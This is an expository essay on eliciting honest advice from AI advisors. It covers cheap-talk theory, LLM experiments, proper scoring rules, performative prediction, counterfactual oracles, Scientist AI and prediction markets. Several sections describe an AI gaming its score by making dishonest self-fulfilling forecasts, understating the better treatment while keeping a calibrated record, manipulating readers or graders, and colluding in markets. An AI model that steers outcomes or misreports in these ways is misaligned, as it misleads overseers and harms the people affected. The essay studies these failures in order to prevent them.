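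The ministry's average loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. It is 0.0833 with no advice, 0.0208 with an honest answer to the original question, and 0.0352 in this equilibrium. The biased advisor therefore reduces the loss by about 77% as much as an honest yes or no would.

The ministry would do better to keep taking the answers literally. The advisor would then say "yes" above 0.38, and the ministry would lose 0.0280 on average, less than in equilibrium. Each time the ministry corrects for exaggeration, its decisions improve for the moment, but the advisor then exaggerates more. The ministry could avoid this cycle by publishing a fixed response to each answer and keeping to it.

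The formula also shows when a richer format would be useful. The table compares the most informative equilibrium when the advisor can say only yes or no with the most informative equilibrium when it can send any single message.

| Advisor's bias | Most intervals with any message | Ministry's loss, any message | "Yes" means above | Ministry's loss, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.48 | 0.0209 |
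| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.42 | 0.0224 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.34 | 0.0272 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.26 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 | no information | 0.0833 |

Restricting an advisor with a bias of 0.01 to yes-or-no answers makes the ministry's loss about six times as large. At a bias of 0.12, the restriction changes nothing, because even from a full report the ministry would learn only which of two intervals contains the true value. The restriction therefore does the most harm when the advisor's bias is small, and it gives no protection against more biased advisors.

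A conversation can convey more than a single message can. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) show in *Straight Talk* that when the advisor's bias is between 0.125 and about 0.354, a long exchange makes better outcomes possible, and outcomes improve as the exchange gets longer. This range includes biases above 0.25, at which a single message conveys nothing. A format that allows only one answer rules out these exchanges.

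### Language models as biased advisors

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave as this theory predicts. They told each model the state, the model's own bias and the payoff rule, and asked it to send one message to a receiver. Their original experiment made 12,000 calls to four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B). They later added further tests and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, bringing the total to 39,569 calls.

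The models revealed far more than the equilibrium predicts. On a scale from 0 (no information about the state) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. This average excludes Llama, which broke the required format too often.

The models typically reported the true merit plus their bias, so a merit of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12 produced a report of about 0.62. A receiver that has learned this pattern can subtract 0.12 and recover the true merit, so the exaggeration gains the model nothing. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff instead of to be honest made almost no difference.

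One possible explanation is that training has made these models averse to lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) analyzes senders whose payoffs fall more when they tell bigger lies. In the equilibria it focuses on, senders in low states reveal their exact state, while those in high states pool, so their reports don't identify the exact state. The models' reports resembled the revealing part of that pattern, but the experiment didn't test whether an aversion to lying produced them.

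Ignorance of the theory doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The older models almost never did. But no reasoning model adopted the equilibrium without this hint.

The models had no reason to be vague, because the researchers calculated the receiver's response from the messages that each model had actually sent, so the receiver would decode a consistent exaggeration correctly. Against such a receiver, the advisor's loss is *b*² under full revelation, or 0.0144 at a bias *b* of 0.12, and 0.0496 under the equilibrium strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that the results don't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the advisor.

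The results also show little about advisors trained to pursue a goal. These models read about a payoff in a prompt but never received it. An advisor rewarded for approvals over millions of training cases might behave quite differently.

Simulations with much simpler learners have produced conflicting results. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained a sender and a receiver together for up to ten million rounds. The pair settled into equilibrium, and the sender revealed less as its bias grew. At intermediate biases, it revealed about as much as in the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one.

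Calvano and colleagues instead assumed that the receiver always knows the sender's current rule, and found that a biased sender never settles on one rule. It uses one message for all the highest states, or a few messages for groups of them. For lower states, it keeps switching to messages that previously meant higher states, and the receiver keeps adjusting its response. Both sides do better than in the best equilibrium. The researchers suspect that a receiver that adjusted more slowly would get less information. A ministry that reviews its advisor once a year would be such a receiver.

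In both simulations, the sender had as many messages as there were states. A yes-or-no format might make the language models' habit of exaggerating more harmful. Suppose a model exaggerates by 0.12 and is asked whether the drug's merit is above 0.5. It would answer "yes" whenever the merit was above 0.38. Even if the ministry knew the exact bias, it could no longer subtract it, and its average loss would be 0.0244, compared with zero if the model had reported a number.

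### When the format is narrower than the decision

A short list of answers can restrict a persuader when the decision has more options than the list has answers. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies persuaders who can commit to a rule but have only *k* messages. It shows that the limit matters only if *k* is smaller than both the number of possible states and the number of options. In one example, a loan officer sends grades to a bank and wants it to approve as many loans as possible. The bank can refuse a loan or offer one of two products, which are meant for two kinds of good borrower. With three grades, the officer can recommend either product or neither. With only two, the officer can no longer steer borrowers toward both products, and the bank makes fewer loans.

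Suppose the ministry can fund one of three drugs, and exactly one of them works. The chances are 40% for drug A, 35% for B and 25% for C. The ministry will fund a drug only if it is at least 80% sure the drug works. The advisor wants the ministry to fund a drug but doesn't care which one.

If the advisor can commit but has only two answers, its best plan is to recommend A or nothing. It recommends A whenever A works and in just enough other cases to keep the recommendation 80% reliable, so it recommends A half the time in total. The ministry gains nothing from following this advice, because 80% is the lowest reliability it will accept. With three answers, the advisor can name the working drug every time, and the ministry always funds the right one. The yes-or-no format therefore halves the advisor's success and also hurts the ministry.

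The effect is even stronger when the advisor can't commit. If it can choose among three answers, it has no reason to name the wrong drug, because it benefits equally whichever one is funded, so the ministry can believe it. With only two answers, at least one must leave the ministry unwilling to fund anything, because no two of the drugs account for 80% of cases. The advisor always gives the other answer, so the ministry learns nothing and funds no drug.

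Aybas and Turkel also bound how much each additional message can help a persuader. If the worst outcome is worth zero to the persuader, going from *k* messages to *k* + 1 raises the value of persuasion by at most 2/(*k* − 1) of its previous level. A third message can at most triple the value, while an eleventh can add at most 22%. Most of the effect of restricting the format therefore comes from reducing a handful of possible answers to two.

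This limit applies to one decision at a time. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) considers a persuader who faces many independent copies of the same problem and communicates through a channel with limited capacity. By planning all its messages together, the persuader can get arbitrarily close to the highest payoff that the channel's total capacity allows.

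For the three drugs, a recommendation that is right 80% of the time requires only about 0.64 bits of information on average. Suppose the ministry faces hundreds of such choices and allows the advisor one yes or no for each. If the advisor answers them separately, it gets something funded half the time. If it can use the combined string of answers to encode recommendations for the whole batch, it can get something funded almost every time. The ministry can prevent this by acting on each answer before asking the next question, provided the advisor can't predict that question.

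## Probabilities, and forecasts that change what they forecast

The advisors in the cheap-talk models can exaggerate because nobody checks their messages against the facts. They would have less room to exaggerate if they gave probabilities for observable events. If the advisor gives the heart drug a 70% chance of success, the ministry can wait three years, see what happened and reward the advisor by a formula it fixed beforehand. No formula could score "the drug shows real promise" in this way, because that statement is compatible with both success and failure.

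A single outcome can't refute the forecast, since a drug with a 70% chance of working fails three times in ten. But over hundreds of forecasts, the ministry can check whether the drugs the advisor put at 70% succeeded about 70% of the time. If the ministry also scores the forecasts with the right formula, the advisor does best on average by always reporting the probability it actually believes, even where nobody could prove that it had lied.

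### The Brier and log scores

A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and two are widely used. Let *p* be the probability the advisor announces, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a loss of (*p* − *y*)². The log score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The log score is never positive, and the advisor does better the closer it is to zero.

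Suppose the advisor believes that the event has probability *q*. Its expected Brier loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The advisor's announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. An advisor that believes 70% expects a Brier loss of 0.21 if it announces 70% and 0.25 if it announces 90%. For the log score, the expected payment is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the payment is highest at *p* = *q*.

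The first of the Brier loss's two terms measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event itself is. Because of the second term, even a perfect forecaster loses 0.25 on a coin toss and almost nothing on a near-certainty. This term does no harm as long as the advisor can't affect how predictable the event is.

### When the announcement moves the event

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the chance of the event it forecasts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where customers rearrange their finances to suit the model until the model no longer works. Sometimes people want a forecast to change the outcome. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, a timely warning that a patient may develop a disease is meant to help prevent it.

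Suppose the ministry publishes the advisor's forecast for a second drug, whose success depends heavily on how much effort hospitals put into using it. If the advisor announces *p*, the drug succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The forecast matches the probability it produces only when *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5.

| Announced chance | Chance that results | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
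|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. The advisor scores best by announcing either 0% or 100%, though it believes neither, because an extreme forecast makes the drug's success easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the penalty for being 20 points off. The two extremes score equally well, but the drug succeeds 20% of the time if the advisor announces 0% and 80% of the time if it announces 100%. Any slight preference the advisor has will therefore determine which one it announces, and that preference can't be detected from the score.

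Whether a real advisor would exploit this depends on how its developers built it. A model that learned only to predict past events was never rewarded for influencing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways the behavior could still arise. The model might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between models, or between the companies selling them, might favor those whose forecasts come true. A model trained on history might generalize badly once it can affect events, and future developers might stop using today's gradual training methods. The paper also notes that, in the worst case, the incentive could favor forecasts that lead to people's deaths, because dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

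### How far the best forecast strays from the truth

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how general this problem is. The paper defines an honest forecast as a fixed point, one the advisor still believes after allowing for the effect of announcing it. For any strictly proper scoring rule the ministry uses, there are situations where the only honest forecast scores worse than a dishonest one. The paper also proves that if forecasts affect events in a smooth but otherwise random way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

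Under the Brier loss, if the advisor moves its announcement a small amount *d* away from the honest figure, the inaccuracy grows only in proportion to *d*², while the unpredictability changes in proportion to *d*. A small enough lie in the right direction therefore lowers the expected loss. The exception is an honest forecast of exactly 50%, because unpredictability peaks there and small moves barely reduce it. In that case, lying lowers the expected loss only if each point announced moves the real chance by more than half a point, as it does for the second drug.

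Weaker influence still distorts the forecast. Suppose the honest figure for the heart drug is 70%, and each extra point announced raises the real chance by a fifth of a point. The advisor scores best by announcing about 77%, and the drug then succeeds 71% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the announced and the real chance is at most the strength of the influence times the announcement's distance from 50%. With an influence of 0.2, the gap cannot exceed ten points.

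The log score, which developers also use to train language models to predict text, keeps the advisor from announcing 0% or 100%, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite, but it doesn't restore honesty. For the second drug, the advisor scores best by announcing about 84% or 16%. After an announcement of 84%, the drug succeeds only 70% of the time.

For a yes-or-no event, some scoring rules can bring the advisor as close to honesty as the ministry likes, provided the ministry knows a limit on the forecast's influence. These rules make the stakes vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a human expert who would get millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but a few cents for accuracy near one-half, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. When there are three or more possible outcomes, as in predicting which of three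 drugs will work best, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

### Choosing among honest forecasts

An advisor may also have several honest forecasts to choose from. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based partly on that figure. Given how the example assumes readers respond, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest forecasts, because each becomes accurate once published. By choosing which one to publish, the AI determines how likely a run is, without saying anything false.

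One remedy is to stop the advisor from optimizing its forecast and the outcome together. Developers can record what happened after the last forecast, treat those results as fixed, and train the advisor to match them. If the advisor first announces 100% for the second drug, the drug succeeds 80% of the time, so the next forecast is 80%, followed by 68%, 61% and so on toward 50%. In the bank example, the procedure leads to 90% from any starting point above 60% and to 10% from any starting point below it. The advisor no longer chooses the outcome to suit its score, but the starting forecast can decide whether the bank survives. A market in which every trader is small also ends up near an honest forecast.

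Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, keep the reward but subtract an estimate of the outcome's unpredictability from the loss, leaving only the forecast's inaccuracy. This is meant to remove the advisor's incentive to steer toward predictable outcomes. For the second drug, the advisor would then lose 0.04 by announcing 0% or 100% and nothing by announcing 50%.

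The estimate requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. Results from several hospitals might supply them if the advisor forecasts the same chance of success with the drug at each hospital, but a single national approval decision provides only one outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) instead adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

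### The counterfactual oracle

The scoring repairs leave the advisor able to influence the event and try to make that influence unprofitable. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead reward the advisor only when it has no influence. Their counterfactual oracle writes its answer before anyone knows whether people will read it. With a small probability, an erasure event *E* then occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system stores it, waits for the result, looks up that result in a source chosen beforehand and rewards the advisor by a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the advisor gets zero and its operators shut it down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

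*R* = *I*_*E* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_*E* is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the advisor's answer and *S* is the scoring rule.

The advisor can be rewarded only for erased answers, so its best answer is the expected value of *F* given that its answer is erased. Nobody has read *o* in those cases, so *o* can't affect *F*, and the ordinary proof that honesty maximizes expected reward applies again. An answer that tricks its readers into releasing the advisor gets no reward, because they read it only after the episode has ended with a reward of zero.

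This protection works only if the advisor can't predict whether an erasure will happen. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, every possible answer would score zero, and it would have no incentive to answer truthfully. The advisor must also be unable to manipulate the automated system.

The ministry could ask for hundreds of figures in one answer, because the system can add up the scores for many quantities within one erasure event. The ministry could also ask which result is most likely and how likely it is, using a scoring rule that gives higher scores for higher probabilities when they are accurate. The advisor then has a reason both to name the most likely result and to report its probability honestly.

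Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. If the forecast is public, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecasts 6, but a public forecast of 10.5 would come true. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error in public episodes did not, because it was still forecasting the profit each company would make if nobody saw the forecast. Even when the oracle predicts that profit perfectly, its public forecast is too low for every profitable company.

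Sometimes people want the forecast in silence. A ministry trying to prevent a drug shortage wants to know whether hospitals will run out if nobody raises the alarm. If it wants to know how hospitals will behave after it publishes the figure, it needs a different forecast.

The design can answer only questions that an automated system can grade in a world where nobody has read the answer. To learn whether a treatment will work, people have to commit to testing it after an erasure, when they have no advice in its favor. A request for a dosing plan fails because nobody can follow an erased plan, so there is no result to score. The ministry must also do without the erased answer. It can't ask a second counterfactual oracle the same question, because the first would predict this and might describe a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

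Feedback is also scarce. If the chance of erasure is 1% and the ministry asks 100 questions a year, only about one answer a year is scored. For a question like the one about the heart drug, the result takes another three years.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a counterfactual oracle differently. The system plans in a model of a world that its designers deliberately made different from the real one, then carries out the planned action in the real world.

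### Forecasting the result of each option

The ministry could also avoid self-defeating forecasts by asking what would happen under each decision it might take. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that responds to a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases by imposing social distancing, which prevents the rise. In their simplified version, the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, and cases rise only if it doesn't act. Any single probability the forecaster announces is then wrong. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whichever the government chooses, because it affects cases only through that choice.

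Asking for a separate forecast for each option gives the advisor a new way to mislead, even though the format looks ideal for advice. Suppose the ministry can fund one of two treatments for a rare disease. The first works with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.05. The ministry asks the advisor for both probabilities, funds the treatment with the higher forecast, and grades that forecast with the Brier score once the result is known.

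If the advisor is honest, the ministry funds the first treatment, and the advisor expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it instead reports 4% for the first treatment and an honest 5% for the second, the ministry funds the second, and the advisor's expected loss falls by more than three quarters, to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The chance of success falls from 70% to 5%.

An audit of the advisor's record wouldn't expose this. The ministry never tries the first treatment, so it never learns that the 4% was false. The treatments it does fund succeed 5% of the time, as forecast, so the advisor would have a perfectly calibrated record while steering the ministry toward near-certain failure.

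The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this incentive in 2010. As Hudson recounts, they proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the better forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the incentive for a single advisor. Hudson's solution is to score rival advisors against each other.

### Choosing at random, and paying for success

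In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues explain that the problem arises because only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. The known fix is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing that option.

Suppose the ministry funds the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Dividing the loss on the funded treatment by the probability of funding it cancels out these probabilities, so the advisor's total expected loss is the sum of its expected losses on the two forecasts. If it reports honestly, that total is 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575. If it reports 4% for the first treatment, its expected loss on that forecast alone rises to 0.6456 and its total to 0.6931, so understating the better treatment's chances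 no longer reduces its loss.

Without the division, the advisor would do better by lying. If the ministry chose at random but used the ordinary Brier score, the advisor's penalty would be about 0.19 for honesty and about 0.11 for the lie.

Much of the harm from this fix falls on patients. One time in ten, the ministry has to fund a treatment that it believes will almost certainly fail, which lowers the average chance of success from 70% to 63.5%. Lowering the random share to 1% keeps the average above 69%, but the ministry then has to multiply the loss by 100 when the worse treatment comes up. Hudson notes that training an AI this way takes more and more data as the share shrinks, and that people often can't bring themselves to take a sufficiently bad option just because it was drawn at random. If the ministry is expected to back out, the advisor has its old incentive again.

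*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists further ways around the problem, including scoring the advisor on proxies or on outcomes that arrive before the decision. This works only if such an outcome exists and tracks what the ministry cares about.

The ministry can also pay the advisor for results, with 1 for a success and nothing for a failure. The advisor then wants the ministry to fund the better treatment but has little reason to state the exact probabilities. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus to fix this. The bonus must be smaller than the gap in value between the options, so that the advisor never gives up a better result for a more predictable one. With a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − Brier loss), the advisor in the two-treatment example earns an average of 1.095 if it is honest and about 0.53 if it understates the first treatment's chance of success. The bonus makes the advisor accurate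 about the treatment the ministry funds, but not necessarily about the one it rejects.

Rewarding the advisor for results requires the ministry to assign a numerical value to every outcome it cares about, which Hudson calls a famously difficult part of AI alignment. If the ministry counts only survival, the advisor has no incentive to take kidney failure into account. The scheme can also fail if an outcome affects the ministry's own values or its ability to report honestly what happened.

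### An advisor with no stake in the outcome

All these schemes assume an advisor that optimizes for a high score, and they try to make honesty the way to get one. The Scientist AI proposal instead aims for an advisor that has no goals. In its latest version, from July 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor trained to output the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data.

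The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that no part of the training process may reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. For example, developers couldn't choose between two versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and later results may be included as ordinary observations in the data for a future training run. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

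A separate program, the Scaffold, chooses which figure to publish. It looks for one that the Predictor would still give if its input said that the Scaffold was about to publish that figure. For the second drug, the predicted chance of success if the Scaffold published 100% is 80%, so 100% fails this test, and only 50% passes. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all pass, and the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. It would presumably publish 10%.

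This lets whoever writes the criteria, rather than the advisor, choose which outcome the forecast brings about. That is an improvement, because people can inspect the criteria but not an advisor's hidden preference. But the published figure is still a way to steer depositors, and a reader who sees only "10%" can't tell that "90%" would have been equally honest.

The Scaffold can also withhold an answer. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail to compare the chance of a specified harm if it publishes the answer with the chance if it stays silent, and it stays silent if publishing would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) A rise in risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The rule rests on the assumption that silence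 is the cautious choice, which may be false for a ministry deciding on a drug while patients are dying.

A component called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor assigns each a probability. Along with "70%", the ministry might see the Predictor's probability that the drug harms people with weak kidneys.

### Objections to Scientist AI

One objection is that any sufficiently capable system that aims to predict accurately will learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system learns this only if influencing the world improves its training signal, and theirs trains on data that its answers can't change. This directly addresses the problem with the second drug, because the Predictor's reward never depends on whether the drug actually succeeds. But developers would have to keep to the rule of training only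 on such data, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to keep whichever version performs best in use.

Training could also accidentally produce a Predictor with harmful aims. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability is at most *C* × *R*. They group predictors that fit the training target about equally well. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

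They offer this figure only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition depends heavily on it. If a single flaw led a predictor to misjudge all such messages, the share could be close to 1%. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

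The argument also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. A single false number can make the better of two treatments look worse than it is. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for giving that number to steer the choice, but the theorem provides little assurance against one such error.

Another objection is that the Predictor's answers might not express everything it has learned. Bengio and colleagues reply that its stated reasons feed into its forecasts, so reasons that don't support the conclusion should worsen its training score. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because the system may encode beliefs that it can't put into words.

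The proposal also sets out requirements for some components, such as the system that separates facts from claims in the training data, without yet supplying the methods to build them. The safety argument leaves out deliberate misuse and data that someone has selected to steer the forecasts. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer in a larger system and would supplement it with other, partly independent controls.

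Repeated questions weaken the guardrail much as they weaken the counting bound. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the Scaffold publishes twenty answers, each raising the log-odds of the same harm by 0.4, so that every answer passes. If the increases add up, the chance of harm goes from 1% to about 97%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could combine this way, and suggest dividing a fixed total of permitted risk among all the answers in a limited period.

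## Checking forecasters against each other

A ministry that can't tell whether one advisor is lying can ask several, and pay them so that each gains by correcting the others. Prediction markets work this way. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, such as the success of the heart drug. If a contract costs 70 cents, traders who think the drug has an 80% chance of success expect to make ten cents per contract, so they buy. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Once nobody wants to risk more money, the ministry can read the price as the traders' joint forecast.

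Markets of human traders have a good forecasting record. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites comparisons in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange for election bets, beat major opinion polls 451 times out of 591. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight.

### Paying for corrections

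A question that interests only a few experts may attract no trades, because every bet needs somebody to take the other side. Hanson's market scoring rule replaces the other side with a formula. The market displays a current probability, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score for the new figure and pays the score for the old one. With the log score, moving the forecast from *p* to *p*′ earns

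*b* × ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* × ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't,

where *b* sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose *b* is $100 and the ministry opens the market at 50%. One advisor reads the trial's mortality figures and moves the forecast to 80%. Another notices that the trial excluded patients with weak kidneys and lowers it to 70%, which is the true chance. An advisor working for the manufacturer then raises it to 90%, and somebody moves it back to 70%.

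| Change in the forecast | Payment if the drug succeeds | Payment if it fails | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | $47.00 | −$91.63 | $5.41 |
| 80% to 70% | −$13.35 | $40.55 | $2.82 |
| 70% to 90% | $25.13 | −$109.86 | −$15.37 |
| 90% to 70% | −$25.13 | $109.86 | $15.37 |

The manufacturer's advisor loses $15.37 on average, all of which goes to whoever restores the forecast. The intermediate payments cancel out, so the ministry's gain or loss depends only on where the forecast started and ended. The ministry pays $33.65 if the drug succeeds and collects $51.08 if it fails. Because the forecast started at 50%, the ministry can never lose more than $69.31, however many advisors take part.

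A manipulator may even improve the market by attracting better-informed traders. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which the other traders don't know what price the manipulator is aiming for. The more uncertain they are about that price, the more they can gain from good information, and the more of it they may gather.

But $15 would not deter a manufacturer that hopes for national approval. To make the same push cost $1 million on average, *b* would have to be about $6.5 million, and the ministry would risk losing about $4.5 million.

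An advisor can also profit from false forecasts within the market. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that an advisor that can trade more than once may lie, wait for others to follow, and then collect a larger payment for correcting them. The scoring rule guarantees honesty only from an advisor that considers nothing beyond its current trade.

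### Experiments with manipulators

In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market. Their traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one amount that it wouldn't pay and half learned the other, so they could identify the right amount only by combining their information. In some sessions, the experimenters also rewarded some traders for high prices. These traders bid too much, but prices stayed as accurate as without the rewards because the other traders became more willing to sell.

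A later experiment added observers who had no inside information and had to forecast the asset's value from market prices. Some traders had a stake in the observers' conclusions and tried to influence them by moving prices. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse.

Results look different outside the laboratory, where traders don't know exactly which values are possible and questions about wars, elections or drugs leave far more room for doubt. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet a platform currency that could then be converted into charitable donations. In each market they randomly chose to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or do nothing.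 They skipped any market where a push would have cost more than about $2.

The pushes opened a ten-point gap between the two groups. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. Earlier researchers had mostly expected such a gap to close quickly.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain why a push on the price survives with a model in which each trader starts with their own belief and may shift it toward the price. When 11 simulated traders ignored the price, they undid only about 40% of a push, because each was cautious about how much to bet. When they fully adopted the price as their belief, they undid none of it. A trader who sees the price rise from 70% yesterday to 75% today has to decide whether someone has new information or is manipulating the market, and a five-point move looks plausible as a response to new information.

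The differences between markets fit this account. In some markets, traders could compare the price with a forecast for the same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Those markets undid 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% for the rest, though a difference that size could be chance. Markets with more traders than the median undid 33%, compared with 17% for those with fewer.

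Using real money did not clearly help markets correct manipulated prices. In a follow-up on 110 markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved only part of the way back over the following days. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the push was reversed in those using the redeemable currency, compared with 51% in the original ones.

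Most of these markets were small, with an average of 27 traders in the main experiment at the time of the push. Large exchanges might recover better, although a push there costs more to undo and may look better informed. The experiment may also understate the danger, because Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market, and a manipulator could trade repeatedly.

A manipulator can also do harm without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked participants acting as managers to choose policies using market prices. The managers relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies even when there was no manipulation. An advisor that wants the ministry to ignore an accurate forecast might only need to start a rumor that the market is being manipulated.

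### When the traders are AI systems

Automated programs already make a large share of the trades on Manifold. If AI advisors did nearly all the trading, they would read more and trade more patiently than the people in any human market, but they might also differ much less from one another.

Combining forecasts works because independent errors tend to cancel. If the errors of *N* equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is a single forecaster's error variance multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred forecasters do about as well as two independent ones. A market price can't cancel a shared error either, though it isn't a simple average.

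*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These tests had known answers, so they don't measure forecasting directly, but they suggest that advisors from five different companies are less independent than they appear.

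Shared errors also disable the market's main defense, which is that forecasters can profit by correcting each other's mistakes. When they all make the same mistake, none of them bets against it. Someone who plants a false trial report where all the models will read it can move the price without placing a bet.

The market fails in a different way when all the traders share an aim. Suppose they all want the heart drug approved, and together they move the forecast from 50% to 90%. They lose $7.14 on average, whereas an honest forecast of 70% would have earned them $8.23. The difference is the same $15.37 that the lone manipulator lost, but now the ministry gets it, because no trader corrects the price for a profit. The market then works like a single advisor paid by the log score. One honest outsider with enough money could still correct the price.

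AI traders can learn to hold information back without communicating. In simulations reported in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), trading programs learned by trial and error to underreact to their information, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. These programs were trading for profit, so advisors that a ministry paid for accuracy might hold back less.

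### Prices that depend on the decision

A decision market can help a ministry predict what each of its options would lead to. Traders bet on the result of each option and get their money back on the options the ministry doesn't take. Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and later suggested basing government policy on them, an idea called futarchy. The log version of the market scoring rule suits these markets well because, as Hanson proves, it is the only version in which a bet that a drug will succeed if the ministry approves it leaves the displayed chance of approval unchanged.

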